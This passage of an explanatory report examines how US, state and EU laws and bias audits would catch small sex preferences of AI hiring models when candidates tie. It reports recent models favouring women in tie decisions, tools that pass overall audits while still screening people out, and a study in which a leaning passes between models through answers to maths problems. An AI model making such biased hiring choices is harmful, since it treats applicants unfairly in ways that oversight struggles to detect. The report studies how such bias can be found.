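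An executive order can't repeal a statute, so applicants can still bring disparate impact claims themselves, as Mobley did. But they rarely have an employer's selection rates, which a federal agency could demand. Small preferences between equal candidates have always been hard to catch through such claims, and fewer officials are now looking for them.

The order does not apply to disparate treatment. That could matter to Mark, since most of the recent models tested favoured women, and the Supreme Court ruled in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) that members of a majority group face the same standard of proof as anyone else.

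### What a New York City audit would show

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year and to notify candidates. The audit compares selection rates, or rates of high scores, by sex and by race, but the law sets no ratio that a tool must reach. The audit doesn't cover age, so it would not test the claim of Mobley's collective.

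Suppose a model always chooses between one woman and one man. In ties, it picks the woman 56.9 per cent of the time, as in Rozado's hiring experiment. Otherwise it chooses on merit and picks each sex equally often. The table shows what an audit of all its decisions would find.

| Share of decisions that are ties | Men's selection rate divided by women's | Decisions at which the expected gap becomes significant |
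|---|---|---|
| All | 0.76 | About 200 |
| Half | 0.87 | About 800 |
| One in ten | 0.97 | About 20,000 |

The bias in ties is the same in every row. An audit of an ordinary applicant pool, where few decisions are ties, would report a ratio close to 1, and most employers don't make 20,000 such decisions a year. The law would be better at detecting this bias if it also required a swap test. Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, mentions Stanford research with a similar lesson, that a tool can pass an audit of its overall results and still systematically screen people out.

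Enforcement has also been poor. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that the state comptroller found the city's enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025. The city had misrouted complaints and reviewed published audits only superficially. It has agreed to carry out most of the comptroller's recommendations. Fines reach $1,500 for each violation after the first, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

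### Colorado, Connecticut and Illinois

Colorado's 2024 AI law required makers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Legislators postponed it to June 30, 2026, and the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14 of that year. Mills writes that the reasonable care standard still applies, but this account is doubtful because it closely matches the 2024 law and overlooks the postponement.

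If the duty survived, it would cover a small preference between equal options only if a careful company would have looked for one. A plaintiff could argue that a careful company would, now that a swap test is so easy to run. Without the duty, Mark could rely only on ordinary discrimination law.

According to Mills, Connecticut's SB 5 has barred employers since October 1, 2026 from using their reliance on automated technology as a defence to a discrimination claim. Lin had already refused to distinguish between software and human decision-makers under federal law, writing that doing so could "gut" discrimination law. The act covers tools whose output "meaningfully alters" an employment decision, and a ranking that settles a tie surely does that. But Mark would still have to prove the discrimination. The state's human rights commission may consider an employer's anti-bias testing, which gives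 employers some reason to test for leanings when candidates tie, though good results don't guarantee protection.

Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect. A claimant need not prove that the system's makers were prejudiced, but would again have to show an effect, and a small one is hard to detect in overall hiring figures.

Applicants can't bring any of these claims if they don't know that software assessed them. Claims Journal gives this as one reason for the small number of lawsuits. Connecticut's fuller disclosure duties, which begin in October 2027, cover a tool's purpose and the kinds of data it uses. In California, the plaintiffs in *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in January 2026, argue that consumer-reporting law already gives applicants a right to know about the profiles and scores that Eightfold produces. If they win,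 applicants could see their scores, but not what the same CV would have scored under another name.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act classes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Makers must examine their training and test data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. Employers must assign competent people to oversee the system. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest. Whether they apply to makers of hiring software in December 2026 therefore depends on that postponement.

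The duty to look for bias applies before anyone has lost a job and doesn't depend on intent, so it suits inherited bias better than a lawsuit does. But the act sets no maximum gap between groups and doesn't specifically require swap tests on equal candidates. Examining the data may also miss a leaning, since Liu and colleagues found that one can pass from one model to another through answers to maths problems.
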